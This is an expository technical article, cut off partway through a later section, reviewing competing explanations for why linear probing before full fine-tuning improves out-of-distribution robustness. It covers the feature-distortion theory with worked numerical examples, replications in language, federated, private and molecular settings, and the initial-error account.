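# Why linear probing before full fine-tuning improves robustness: the competing explanations

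## Linear probing, full fine-tuning and the result to be explained

A pretrained network has already learned from a large, general dataset, such as a million unlabeled photographs. Users then adapt it to a narrower task with a smaller labeled dataset. The two standard ways to do this are linear probing (LP), which trains only the last layer, and full fine-tuning (FT), which trains every layer. A third method, LP-FT, does LP and then FT. In 2022, researchers at Stanford reported that LP-FT was on average about ten percentage points more accurate than FT when the test data differed from the training data. Researchers have since offered at least five explanations for this result.

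The example will be Living-17, a task in which a network sorts animal photographs into 17 categories. One category is "bear", and the bears in the training photographs are black bears and sloth bears. New photographs of these two species are in-distribution (ID) test data because they come from the same source as the training set. Photographs of brown bears and polar bears are out-of-distribution (OOD) test data. Their correct label is still "bear", but the network saw no labeled examples of these species during adaptation.

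The pretrained part of the network is the backbone. It turns a photograph $x$ into a vector of numbers $\phi(x)$, the features; for the ResNet-50 network common in this literature there are 2,048 of them. The head is a single linear layer, new for each task, with a weight matrix $V$ and a bias $b$. It turns features into one score per class, $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

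$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. The residual is the correct answer minus the prediction, $\delta = e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the correct position and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there were only three classes, bear, cat and ape, and the network gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 when shown a sloth bear. The loss would be about 0.36 and the residual would be (0.3, −0.2, −0.1).

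Every gradient in the network contains this residual. A gradient step on one example changes the head's weights in proportion to $\delta\,\phi(x)^\top$ and pushes the features in the direction $V^\top\delta$. So a confident, correct prediction moves almost nothing. The push on the backbone also passes through $V$, which means that the state of the head when training starts determines what happens to the backbone first. (With an all-zero head, the backbone does not move at all on the first step.)

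### The three procedures

In LP, the user freezes the backbone and fits the head to the features it produces from the training images, using ordinary logistic regression. On Living-17, this trains about 35,000 parameters and leaves more than 20 million in the backbone unchanged.

In full fine-tuning (FT), the user attaches a head with random or zero weights, then trains the head and backbone together by gradient descent for several passes through the training data.

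LP-FT first runs LP to completion. It then attaches the fitted head to the pretrained backbone, which LP leaves unchanged, and runs gradient descent on both. Apart from any differences in hyperparameter tuning, this second stage differs from plain FT only in the head it starts with. The first stage adds little computation, since fitting a linear layer takes far less than training a deep network.

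### The 2022 result

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the three procedures on ten distribution shifts, using six training sets. Living-17 and the related Entity-30 test models on unseen subtypes of known categories. For DomainNet, models were trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of objects. For FMoW, they were trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, were tested on STL, which comes from a different source, and on CIFAR-10.1, which was designed to closely match CIFAR-10. Models trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, were tested on four sets, including one of sketches and one of images chosen to be hard.

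Most of the backbones were ResNet-50 networks pretrained without labels using MoCo. For DomainNet the group used a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text from the web, and for ImageNet they used a CLIP vision transformer. They tried six learning rates for FT and for the second stage of LP-FT, ran each setting three times, and chose among the settings by ID validation accuracy, without using OOD data. ImageNet took more compute, so they tried three learning rates there and ran each setting once, keeping the total number of training passes equal between FT and LP-FT.

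Accuracies in percent, from Kumar and colleagues, with ID first and OOD second:

| Task | FT | LP | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (6 ID sets, 10 OOD sets) | 85.1 / 59.3 | 82.9 / 66.2 | 85.7 / 68.9 |
| DomainNet | 84.5 / 55.5 | 89.4 / 79.7 | 91.6 / 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 / 92.3 | 91.8 / 82.7 | 97.5 / 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10, tested on STL | 97.3 / 82.4 | 91.8 / 85.1 | 97.5 / 90.7 |
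| Living-17 | 97.1 / 77.8 | 96.5 / 82.2 | 97.8 / 82.6 |
| Entity-30 | 93.6 / 60.7 | 90.6 / 63.2 | 93.7 / 62.3 |
| FMoW | 56.5 / 32.0 | 49.1 / 36.6 | 51.8 / 36.8 |

On average, FT did worse OOD than LP, which is surprising because FT can adjust all the model's parameters while LP trains only the final linear layer. It is also surprising that LP-FT did better than both, since it adjusts all the parameters too.

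DomainNet and CIFAR-10.1 are at opposite ends of the range of shifts. On DomainNet the shift is large, and FT fell 25 points behind LP-FT. This result is a little unusual because FT also lost to LP on ID data, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to a fairly small training set of about 20,000 images. DomainNet alone accounts for roughly a quarter of LP-FT's average OOD gain over FT; without it, the gain is nearer eight points than ten. On CIFAR-10.1 there is hardly any shift, and FT beat LP by ten points, as it usually does on ID data. LP-FT still did best, 1.2 points ahead of FT.

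LP-FT was not clearly best everywhere. On FMoW its ID accuracy fell between those of LP and FT, nearly five points below FT, perhaps because the pretrained features were not good enough for the task. On Entity-30 its OOD accuracy was 0.9 points below LP's, though the error bars overlap. On Living-17, DomainNet and FMoW it led LP OOD by a point or less, also within the error bars. With CLIP backbones on Living-17, LP beat LP-FT OOD, by 78.6 to 77.0 with a ResNet-50 and by 87.6 to 86.1 with a vision transformer. FT was well behind both, at 67.3 and 81.5. LP-FT's OOD advantage over FT is therefore well supported, but its OOD advantage over LP is less consistent and comes largely from the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests.

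LP-FT can have higher OOD accuracy than FT even when their ID accuracy is the same, so higher ID accuracy does not fully explain its advantage. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 training checkpoints at which both methods had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, the LP-FT checkpoint scored 90.2% and the FT checkpoint 81.8%.

The recipe was not new. Levine and colleagues had used it in 2016 to train robot control policies, Kanavati and Tsuneki had used it in 2021 for transfer learning in medical imaging, and a tutorial from the fastai software library taught it to beginners. Similarly, ULMFiT, a 2018 method for text classifiers, unfroze the network layer by layer. None of this earlier work used the recipe for robustness to shifted data. It spread quickly after the Stanford paper. In slides for a talk on the paper, Liang, Ma and colleagues, from the same team, noted that a 2022 method called Model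 Soups had reached record ImageNet accuracy by averaging the weights of many LP-FT runs.

### Where the gain has and has not reappeared

Language models give a weaker version of the result. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, adapted RoBERTa-base, a mid-sized pretrained text model, to eight standard language tasks. On ID test data, LP-FT beat FT on five tasks, lost narrowly on two and tied on one. To test OOD performance, they trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews and evaluated it on three other collections of text. LP-FT beat FT by 1.1 points on one (45.4 against 44.3) and 1.3 on another (73.8 against 72.5), and lost by 0.2 on the third. Those gains are about the size of the variation between random seeds. On a set of medical abstracts, both methods scored 87.1%. LP did worse than FT on all three OOD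 sets, by nearly 16 points on one of them, so the first of the 2022 surprises did not reappear.

Federated learning gives a much stronger version of this result. Many clients, such as hospitals, train one shared model without pooling their data, and each may then fine-tune it on its own records. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) tested each client's fine-tuned model on every other client's data, a kind of OOD test. LP-FT beat FT on all six of their main datasets. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.5% on DomainNet and from 67.9% to 82.8% on digits from five sources, but only from 76.3% to 77.5% on chest X-rays.

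In the federated comparison, both methods start from the shared model's trained head, not a random one, yet FT lost by 10 to 15 points on most of the datasets. An explanation that requires a random head cannot account for this gap. An explanation based on a poor starting head still could, because a trained head can fit a particular client badly.

LP-FT's robustness gain is mostly absent in chemistry. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *RoFt-Mol*, benchmarked eight ways of fine-tuning networks pretrained on molecules. They tested OOD performance on molecules with unfamiliar core structures and on molecules larger than those in the training set. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and averaged it over eight classification datasets. With a backbone called Mole-BERT, LP-FT scored 72.7 against 73.8 for FT on unfamiliar structures,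 and the two tied at 71.8 on larger molecules. With a second backbone, pretrained on labeled data, LP-FT matched FT in one test and trailed it by half a point in the other. With only 50 or 100 labeled molecules, LP-FT ranked among the worst methods. LP alone performed poorly throughout with Mole-BERT and similar backbones, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between general-purpose pretrained features and what the chemical tasks require.

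Scarce data is also a problem for image models. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that with limited training data, fine-tuning a whole vision transformer often lowers accuracy notably, even after a probing stage. *FACT* (2026), a framework for fine-tuning image models on a small, carefully chosen set of labeled examples, still starts its three-phase training with linear probing and cites the 2022 results as support.

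In the image, language and molecule comparisons above that give separate OOD scores for all three methods, wherever LP beat FT, LP-FT also beat FT, by 1.6 to 25 points. Wherever LP lost to FT, adding the probing stage changed the FT score by little more than a point in either direction. LP does well OOD when the pretrained features already suit the shifted data, so LP-FT seems to help mostly by preserving useful features the backbone already had, and to help little when there were few to preserve.

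### Five explanations and two questions

In the feature-distortion account, from Kumar and colleagues, a random head has to change a lot and the backbone changes with it, which moves the features more for inputs like the training data than for other inputs, so the final head fits the OOD features badly. In the initial-error account, probing brings the predictions on the training set closer to the labels, so less error remains to change the backbone. Tomihari and Sato add the head norm, the overall size of the head's weights, which grows sharply during probing; with a large head, a small shift in the features can change the output a lot. The simplicity-bias account concerns which features the adapted network relies on, since trained networks tend to use the easiest cue (a forest background, say) and neglect harder ones (the shape of the animal). The last candidate is calibration, the agreement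 between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Probing also affects calibration, though possibly as a side effect with no bearing on accuracy.

These explanations address two questions, why the features change less under LP-FT (by a factor of about twenty on Living-17) and why a smaller change improves robustness. The residual and the head norm help explain the size of the change, but neither explains by itself why a small change is good. Simplicity bias mainly concerns the second question, and feature distortion is an attempt to answer both. Less change is not always better, since LP does not change the features at all and scored 5.6 points below LP-FT on STL.

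## The feature-distortion account

Kumar and colleagues supported their experiments with a mathematical explanation. For the simplest network with a backbone and a head, they proved that full fine-tuning from a random or zero head gives wrong answers on some inputs outside the range of the training data, even when the pretrained features are perfect. The proof shows how training with a bad head changes the backbone, and why the features change for some inputs and not for others.

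### A network simple enough to analyze

The backbone in this model is a single matrix $B$, which turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features. The head is a vector $v$ of $k$ weights, and the output is one number:

$$f(x) = v^\top B x$$

The task is regression with squared error, not classification. A true backbone $B_\star$ and a true head $v_\star$ give the correct answer, $y = v_\star^\top B_\star x$, for every input, ID or OOD. So one set of features is right for both, and pretraining has supplied a backbone $B_0$ close to it. (The rows of $B_0$ and $B_\star$ have length one and stand at right angles to each other. Rotating the features makes no difference, since the head can undo a rotation.)

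The rows of the matrix $X$ are the training inputs, and the vector $Y$ holds their labels. The training inputs span a subspace $S$ that covers only part of the input space. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features, and training data that span a 5,000-dimensional subspace. $S^\perp$ contains the directions orthogonal to every training input. OOD inputs can have a component in $S^\perp$.

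Training minimizes $\|XB^\top v - Y\|^2$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. Let $r = XB^\top v - Y$ be the vector of training errors (the residual with its sign flipped). The two layers then move as follows:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -2\,v\,r^\top X, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2\,B X^\top r$$

(The main text of the paper prints the gradient for $B$ with the opposite sign; its appendix has it right.)

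Now take any direction $u$ in $S^\perp$. Since $u$ is at right angles to every row of $X$, $Xu = 0$, so

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\,u = -2\,v\,r^\top X u = 0$$

and $Bu = B_0u$ for the whole of training. The features of $u$ stay exactly where pretraining left them, while the features of inputs in $S$ are free to move. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven movement feature distortion. The output for $u$ does change, because the head changes.

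One more fact links the two layers. Working out the rates of change of $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ gives the same expression for both, $-2BX^\top r v^\top - 2vr^\top XB^\top$. Their difference therefore never changes:

$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top$$

Earlier work on linear networks had established this invariant, called balancedness. It means that the head cannot change unless the backbone changes too. If the squared length of the head grows by some amount, the squared size of the backbone grows by the same amount, and all of that growth must occur within $S$.

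### A worked example

A model with two input dimensions and one feature is enough to show the damage. Suppose the pretrained backbone $B_0 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ is perfect and the true head is 1, so the correct output is 0.6 for the input (1, 0) and 0.8 for the input (0, 1). The training set contains only (1, 0), labeled 0.6. The direction of (1, 0) is the training axis, and the direction of (0, 1) is the unseen axis.

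Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed and solves $0.6v = 0.6$ for the head, which gives $v = 1$. The prediction on the unseen axis is then 0.8, the correct value.

FT starts from a head of 0 and trains everything. The backbone's entry for the unseen axis stays at 0.8. Its entry for the training axis, $b$, can move. When training finishes, two equations hold. The network fits its training example, so $vb = 0.6$. Balancedness gives $v^2 - b^2 = 0^2 - 0.6^2 = -0.36$. Substituting $b = 0.6/v$ leads to

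$$v^4 + 0.36\,v^2 - 0.36 = 0$$

whose positive solution is $v^2 \approx 0.446$. So the head ends at about 0.668 and the backbone at (0.898, 0.8). On the training axis the output is 0.668 × 0.898 = 0.6, as it should be. On the unseen axis it is 0.668 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53, a third too low.

Changes in both layers raised the output from 0 to 0.6. The backbone's entry for the training axis grew by half, so the head only needed to reach two-thirds of its correct value. The entry for the unseen axis did not grow, so nothing on that axis compensates for the head being too small. Stopping early would not help, because the head rises steadily from 0 to 0.668, which makes 0.53 the best prediction FT reaches on the unseen axis.

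### The lower bound for full fine-tuning

The main theorem in the paper (Theorem 3.3) covers any number of dimensions. At every moment of training, the OOD error of FT satisfies

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} \;-\; \epsilon\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{ood}}$ is the mean squared error on OOD data, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the true rule written as one weight per input dimension. The factor $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest mean square of the OOD inputs along any direction, so the theorem needs some OOD inputs with a nonzero component in each direction.

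The **head alignment error** $\varphi$ compares the starting head $v_0$ with the true head $v_\star$, and is defined by $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$. It is large when the starting head is zero or is small and random. Probing is supposed to reduce this error.

The **principal angle** $\theta_{\max}(R_0, S^\perp)$ compares $S^\perp$ with $R_0$, the set of input directions that the backbone uses. Its cosine is the smallest length that a unit vector in $R_0$ can have when projected onto $S^\perp$. This cosine is 0.8 in the worked example. If it is zero, inputs in $S^\perp$ never activate some combination of features, and the proof fails.

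The **feature error** $\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the distance between $B_0$ and $B_\star$ after the best possible rotation, and it is zero for perfect features.

The proof shows that FT cannot get the outputs right on both $S$ and $S^\perp$. Features in $S^\perp$ never change, so the outputs there can only be right if the head gets close to $v_\star$. If the head does reach $v_\star$, multiplying the balancedness equation by $v_\star^\top$ on the left and $v_\star$ on the right shows that $\|B^\top v_\star\|^2$ must differ from its starting value by exactly $\varphi^2$. With perfect features the starting value was correct, so the outputs on $S$ are now wrong. In the worked example, a head of 1 would force $b$ up to 1.17, and the network would predict 1.17 on its own training example, where the label is 0.6. Gradient descent on the training data always gets $S$ right, so the outputs on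 $S^\perp$ are wrong.

The table below solves the worked example for several starting heads and sets the final error beside the theorem's lower bound, taking $\Sigma$ to be the identity. (The theorem formally requires one more input dimension. Adding a third axis that the backbone ignores satisfies it and changes none of the numbers.)

| Starting head | Final head | Final backbone | Prediction on the unseen axis (truth 0.80) | Error | Lower bound |
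|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.668 | (0.898, 0.8) | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.740 | (0.811, 0.8) | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.930 | (0.645, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 (probed) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.933 | (0.310, 0.8) | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| −1 | −1 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.80 | 1.60 | 0 |

The damage shrinks as the starting head gets closer to the true one, and a head that is too large also does harm. The head of −1 in the last row gives the worst result, even though the alignment error counts it as perfectly aligned because it squares everything. The backbone flips the sign of its training-axis entry to match the head, while the unseen axis keeps the old sign. This does not contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum.

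The bound is tight in this tiny example but weak at realistic sizes because of the division by $\sqrt{k}$. For a zero head, the part of the bracket before $-\epsilon$ is always below $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is about 0.022 for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. If the feature error is larger than that, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. For comparison, two backbones with nothing in common are about 1.4 apart on the same scale. The bound also guarantees an error in at least one direction outside the training span, not in all of them. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that a stronger version holds, with the smallest principal angle in place of the largest. The theorem is therefore best read as a proof that the mechanism exists, since it cannot predict how many points of accuracy FT will lose.

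The feature-distortion account makes one qualitative prediction that Kumar and colleagues could test on real networks. Since the bound holds at every moment, FT should trail LP on large shifts throughout training, not only after it has overfitted. They therefore chose each method's learning rate and stopping point by OOD test accuracy, which a real user could not do. Average OOD accuracy for FT rose by two points, to 61.3%, but LP still led with 67.1%, so late overfitting evidently explains little of the gap.

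### From a bad head to a probed one

Two further results compare FT with LP. In the first (Theorem 3.5), the ratio of LP's OOD error to FT's goes to zero as the pretrained backbone approaches the true one, no matter when FT stops. This requires good features, and with a weaker backbone FT can have the lower OOD error. The result also requires that the backbone's directions overlap with both $S$ and $S^\perp$. If the backbone in the worked example used only the training axis, FT would only rescale its one feature, and the two methods would make the same predictions. Kumar and colleagues show that a randomly chosen $S$ meets the overlap requirement with probability one.

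On ID data, FT does better than linear probing. If the pretrained features have some error, no head on top of them fits the training data perfectly, but FT can adjust the features until one does. Kumar and colleagues prove that FT has lower ID error under similar conditions, provided that it converges to a local minimum (Proposition 3.6). Together, these results reproduce the tradeoff between ID and OOD accuracy in the 2022 experiments.

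LP-FT is meant to escape the tradeoff, but the theory explains much less about it. Proposition 3.7 assumes perfect pretrained features. Under that assumption, OOD error is always positive for FT from a random head and always zero for LP-FT. This is because LP finds the true head, which makes the training errors all zero. Both gradients above contain $r$ as a factor, so they are zero too, and the second stage of LP-FT changes nothing. The proposition therefore shows only that LP works when the features are perfect.

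That leaves out the most interesting case, in which the features need some improvement and fine-tuning provides it. A theory in which fine-tuning changes nothing after linear probing cannot explain why LP-FT outperforms LP on STL. Kumar and colleagues call the proposition a first-cut result. Their method gives a lower bound on FT's error, but a guarantee for LP-FT would need an upper bound, which they were unable to prove for imperfect features.

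Adding a third input dimension shows what can happen in that case. Let the pretrained backbone be (0.6, 0, 0.8), so pretraining missed the second axis completely. The correct outputs on the three axes are 0.6, $c$ and 0.8. The training set has one example on the first axis and one on the second; the third is unseen, as before. We can find each method's final state using the same two tools, fitting the training data and balancedness. The table shows the final states for a small omission ($c = 0.1$) and a large one ($c = 1$).

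| Method | $c = 0.1$: training error on the missed axis | $c = 0.1$: prediction on the unseen axis (truth 0.80) | $c = 1$: training error on the missed axis | $c = 1$: prediction on the unseen axis (truth 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| FT from a zero head | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.80 |
| LP-FT | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.99 |

With the small omission, the model matches the experiments. LP cannot fully remove the ID error. FT removes it, but its output on the unseen axis falls by a third. LP-FT also removes the error, and its prediction on the unseen axis changes only from 0.800 to 0.803.

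With the large omission, LP-FT does worse than FT. The backbone has to grow a great deal to cover the missed axis, and balancedness makes the head grow with it, from 1 to 1.24, so LP-FT overshoots on the unseen axis. FT needs the same extra growth, but its head started too low, and the two effects happen to cancel exactly. Kumar and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation when they explain why $\epsilon$ enters their bound with a minus sign, and they expect it to be rare. Even so, its existence means that no theorem can rank LP-FT above FT for every backbone, and any guarantee would have to depend on how good the features are.

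Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a nonlinear network that lacks one needed feature after pretraining. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The function to be learned is a sum of $m+1$ such units, each with its own direction. The pretrained network already has $m$ of the directions right and must learn the last one from the new data. Their theorems cover a procedure other than LP-FT, in which the output weights learn much faster than the hidden ones throughout training, but they also simulated LP-FT with 20 pretrained directions, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples.

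LP-FT had a low test error in the early epochs, but the error rose as the model overfitted. By the end, LP-FT had distorted the pretrained features about as much as FT had. Boursier and Flammarion write that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion", and they attribute the distortion to the probed head. While one feature is missing, the best available head gives the other 20 incorrect weights to compensate for it. Once the missing feature starts to form, those weights must shift back, and the pretrained features shift with them.

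This seems to conflict with the Living-17 measurements, where LP-FT moved the features far less than FT did, but several differences could explain the conflict. The simulation ran until the training error was almost zero, whereas Kumar and colleagues stopped each run at its best ID validation accuracy. An entire missing feature may also be a bigger defect than any in a strong image backbone. The two groups also used different measures. Boursier and Flammarion refitted the output weights on the pretraining task and recorded the remaining error, which measures lost information rather than how far the features moved. Their test data came from the training distribution, so the simulation is not direct evidence about OOD accuracy. It does suggest that probing protects the features only temporarily when they are incomplete, and that the stopping point of the second stage matters.

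### How far the features moved

The linear theory makes two predictions about a real network: FT should move ID features more than OOD features, and LP-FT should move both less than FT does. To check them on Living-17, Kumar and colleagues ran each photograph through the ResNet-50 backbone before and after training and took the Euclidean distance between the two feature vectors. The averages, each with an uncertainty of 0.0001, were:

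| Method | ID photographs | OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FT | 0.0188 | 0.0167 |
| LP-FT | 0.0011 | 0.0009 |

LP-FT reduces the change in features 17-fold on ID photographs and about 19-fold on OOD ones. Kumar and colleagues report reductions of 10-fold to 100-fold across their datasets. This is good evidence that the starting head controls how much the backbone changes. But it does little to favor feature distortion over competing accounts, because any account in which probing leads to smaller updates during fine-tuning predicts the same result.

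The account's distinctive prediction is that full fine-tuning moves features unevenly, and the evidence for this is weak. The features of brown bears, polar bears and the other unfamiliar animals moved only 11% less than those of the familiar ones. This difference is in the predicted direction and well outside the measurement error, but the linear theory predicts that features outside the training span don't move at all.

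Part of this mismatch is only apparent. The theory freezes only the part of an input that lies in $S^\perp$, and a photograph of a polar bear has much in common with one of a sloth bear. Suppose training moves features equally strongly in every direction of $S$. An input whose features move 89% as far as those of an ID input of the same length then makes an angle of about 27 degrees with $S$, and the part of it outside $S$ has 46% of its length. A substantial part of the input could therefore lie outside $S$ even when the gap is only 11%.

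That calculation uses the linear model, but deep networks are nonlinear. The same filters process every image, so an update made to fit an image of a black bear also changes the features of a polar bear image, and there may be no image whose features stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues list extending their theory to nonlinear networks as an open problem.

Average distance is also an indirect measure of harm. If fine-tuning rotated all the features together, the distance would be large for every photograph, but a head that rotated with them would lose no accuracy. The damage in the worked example occurred because ID features moved while OOD features did not, so one head could no longer work for both. Average distance cannot distinguish these cases because it omits direction. The figures also don't suggest that LP-FT makes movement more even between ID and OOD features. Under LP-FT, OOD features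 moved about 18% less than ID features, though with numbers this small the difference could be anywhere from zero to a third.

The measurements support the first half of the account (a bad head makes the backbone move) much better than the second half (uneven movement causes the loss of OOD accuracy). Tomihari and Sato likewise name the near-optimal probed head as one key reason LP-FT preserves features, and then examine the size of that head.

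### Private training

Two groups have extended the account to settings where fine-tuning is harder. In *Characterizing the Training Dynamics of Private Fine-Tuning with Langevin Diffusion*, Ke, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning under differential privacy, a guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any single record in its training data. The usual method adds random noise to every gradient step, and each step uses up part of the privacy budget, a fixed limit on total leakage. They modeled this process with Langevin diffusion, which is gradient flow with continuous random noise.

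They show, in theory and in experiments, that private fine-tuning can distort a pretrained backbone. Like Kumar and colleagues, they attribute the distortion to a randomly initialized head that does not match the backbone. They also prove that probing first can reduce the distortion. Their setting includes two-layer networks with ReLU units, which the 2022 theory did not cover. The upper and lower bounds for these networks are approximate because they depend on a new approximation scheme. For two-layer linear networks, they derive upper bounds without that scheme.

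These bounds concern the training loss of private LP and private FT, so they do not extend the 2022 theorem on OOD error. They strengthen the claim that a mismatched head disturbs the backbone, but do not show how the disturbance affects error on shifted data. Privacy also complicates linear probing before fine-tuning, because both stages share one privacy budget and more steps on the head leave fewer for the backbone. The theory of Ke and colleagues implies a tradeoff in how to divide the budget.

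### Federated training

In Chen and colleagues' federated setting, clients start from a trained head, so their theory replaces the random head with one that captures what the clients share but omits what is specific to each. All clients have the same true backbone $B_\star$. The true head of client $i$ combines shared weights, $V_{\text{com}}$, with a weight $\lambda$ on one feature that no other client uses. Fine-tuning starts from $B_\star$ and a head containing only $V_{\text{com}}$.

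After one gradient step of FT on the data of client $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, the row of the backbone that computes feature $j$ has on average become

$$b_j = b_j^\star + \eta\,\lambda\,(V_0)_j\, b_{\text{private}}^\star$$

where $(V_0)_j$ is the starting head's weight on feature $j$. Every shared feature has picked up a trace of the client's private one. For that client this is progress. For everyone else it is contamination, and it grows with $\lambda$, the difference between clients. LP avoids it by putting the weight $\lambda$ in the head, where it belongs. The training error is then zero and, as in Proposition 3.7, the second stage does nothing.

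Chen and colleagues use this to derive two theorems about the loss averaged over all clients. If the clients have similar inputs and differ only in their labeling rules, LP-FT does at least as well as FT after one gradient step. If their inputs also differ, the same holds when $\lambda$ is below a threshold.

The first of these theorems, as stated, seems to need a condition on the learning rate. Before any local training, the average loss over clients is $\lambda^2/2$. Probing to completion on one client changes it to $\lambda^2(C-1)/C$, where $C$ is the number of clients, which is higher for three or more clients. A very small step of FT leaves the loss close to $\lambda^2/2$, so FT would then have the lower loss. By this calculation, LP-FT has the lower loss only if $\eta\,(1 + \|V_{\text{com}}\|^2) \ge 1$, a step large enough for FT to reach or overshoot the client's own labels.

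This first setting also differs more deeply from the 2022 theory, because a client's inputs cover every direction and leave no unseen part of the input space where features could stay unchanged. The data therefore determine every weight of a linear rule, and both methods would compute the same function if trained to convergence. The model describes how a client's peculiarities enter the shared features early in training, which may well happen in real networks, but it does not explain why LP-FT should still be ahead after the 15 epochs of local training in the experiments.

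The experiments are more convincing than the theorems. On DomainNet, FT moved the features much further from those of the shared model than LP-FT did, and larger movement went with larger drops in accuracy on other clients' data. Chen and colleagues' measure, federated feature distortion, is an average distance, like the one for Living-17, so it does not capture unevenness. They also varied the difference between clients directly by swapping some class labels in the five-source digits data, differently for each client. With 20% of labels swapped, LP-FT scored 83.1% on other clients' data and FT 68.8%. With 50% swapped, the scores were 72.3% and 56.2%. LP-FT therefore kept its advantage well beyond the small differences that their second theorem covers.

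Chen and colleagues' most informative test addresses the objection that FT may do worse on other clients simply because it fits its own client's data more closely. They held the training loss near a chosen level (0.1, 0.5 or 1.0) by reversing the direction of the gradient step whenever the loss fell below it. At each level, LP-FT was still more accurate than FT on other clients' digits. They conclude that the advantage comes from reduced feature distortion and not from differences in local optimization. The test rules out a difference in final training loss as the whole explanation, but two networks with equal training loss can still differ in the size and direction of their heads, and in how much error the backbone had to correct during training.

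## The initial-error account: how much is left for fine-tuning to correct

*How to Prepare Your Task Head for Finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) attributes changes in the features to the error that remains when full fine-tuning begins. Probing reduces that error, so the features change less. Kumar and colleagues treat that as an advantage, but Ren and colleagues think the features can change too little. Pretrained features usually need some adjustment for a new task, and a probe that fits the training data perfectly leaves no error for fine-tuning to correct.

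### One update, three factors

The argument starts from a single step of gradient descent. The loss on one training example is

$$-\log p_y = -f_y + \log\sum_j e^{f_j}$$

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score $f_k$ is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore $p - e_y = -\delta$, the negative of the residual. The scores depend on the features through the head $V$, so the gradient with respect to the features is $-V^\top\delta$.

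Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of the features $\phi(x)$ with respect to the backbone's weights $\theta$. By the chain rule, one step on $N$ examples with learning rate $\eta$ changes those weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(x_n)^\top V^\top \delta_n$$

To first order, this changes the features of any input $x$ by $J(x)\,\Delta\theta$, so

$$\phi_{t+1}(x) - \phi_t(x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \underbrace{J(x)J(x_n)^\top}_{\text{kernel}}\ \underbrace{V_t^\top}_{\text{direction}}\ \underbrace{\delta_n}_{\text{energy}}$$

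The kernel is the backbone's neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how strongly a step on $x_n$ also moves the features of $x$. The head determines the direction in which an error on a given class pushes the features. Ren and colleagues call the residual the energy because the features don't move without it. In the bear example, the residual (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) has a length of 0.37. A head of zeros would give each of the three classes a probability of one third, for a residual of length 0.82, and a confident wrong answer can produce a length of at most 1.41.

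Only the kernel depends on the input $x$ whose features are moving. For a linear backbone, the kernel is $x^\top x_n$ times the identity matrix. It is zero when $x$ is orthogonal to the training input $x_n$, so training on $x_n$ leaves the features of $x$ unchanged, as in Kumar and colleagues' theory. Ren and colleagues focus on the head and the residual, which are the same for ID and OOD inputs. Their account therefore explains how much the features move overall, but not why they would move more for some inputs than for others.

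Researchers have since applied the same kind of factorization to language models. For example, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to study how training on one prompt changes a model's answer to another.

### A loose bound on feature change

Adding up the updates gives Proposition 1 of the paper, which bounds the average distance the features move over $T$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|\phi_T(x) - \phi_0(x)\| \;\le\; c\cdot\mathbb{E}_n\,\|e_{y_n} - p_n\|, \qquad c = \eta\, C_1 C_2\, T$$

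The probabilities $p_n$ are the predictions at the start of fine-tuning, so the average on the right is the mean length of the initial residual. $C_1$ is an upper bound on the size of the kernel, and $C_2$ is an upper bound on the size of the head.

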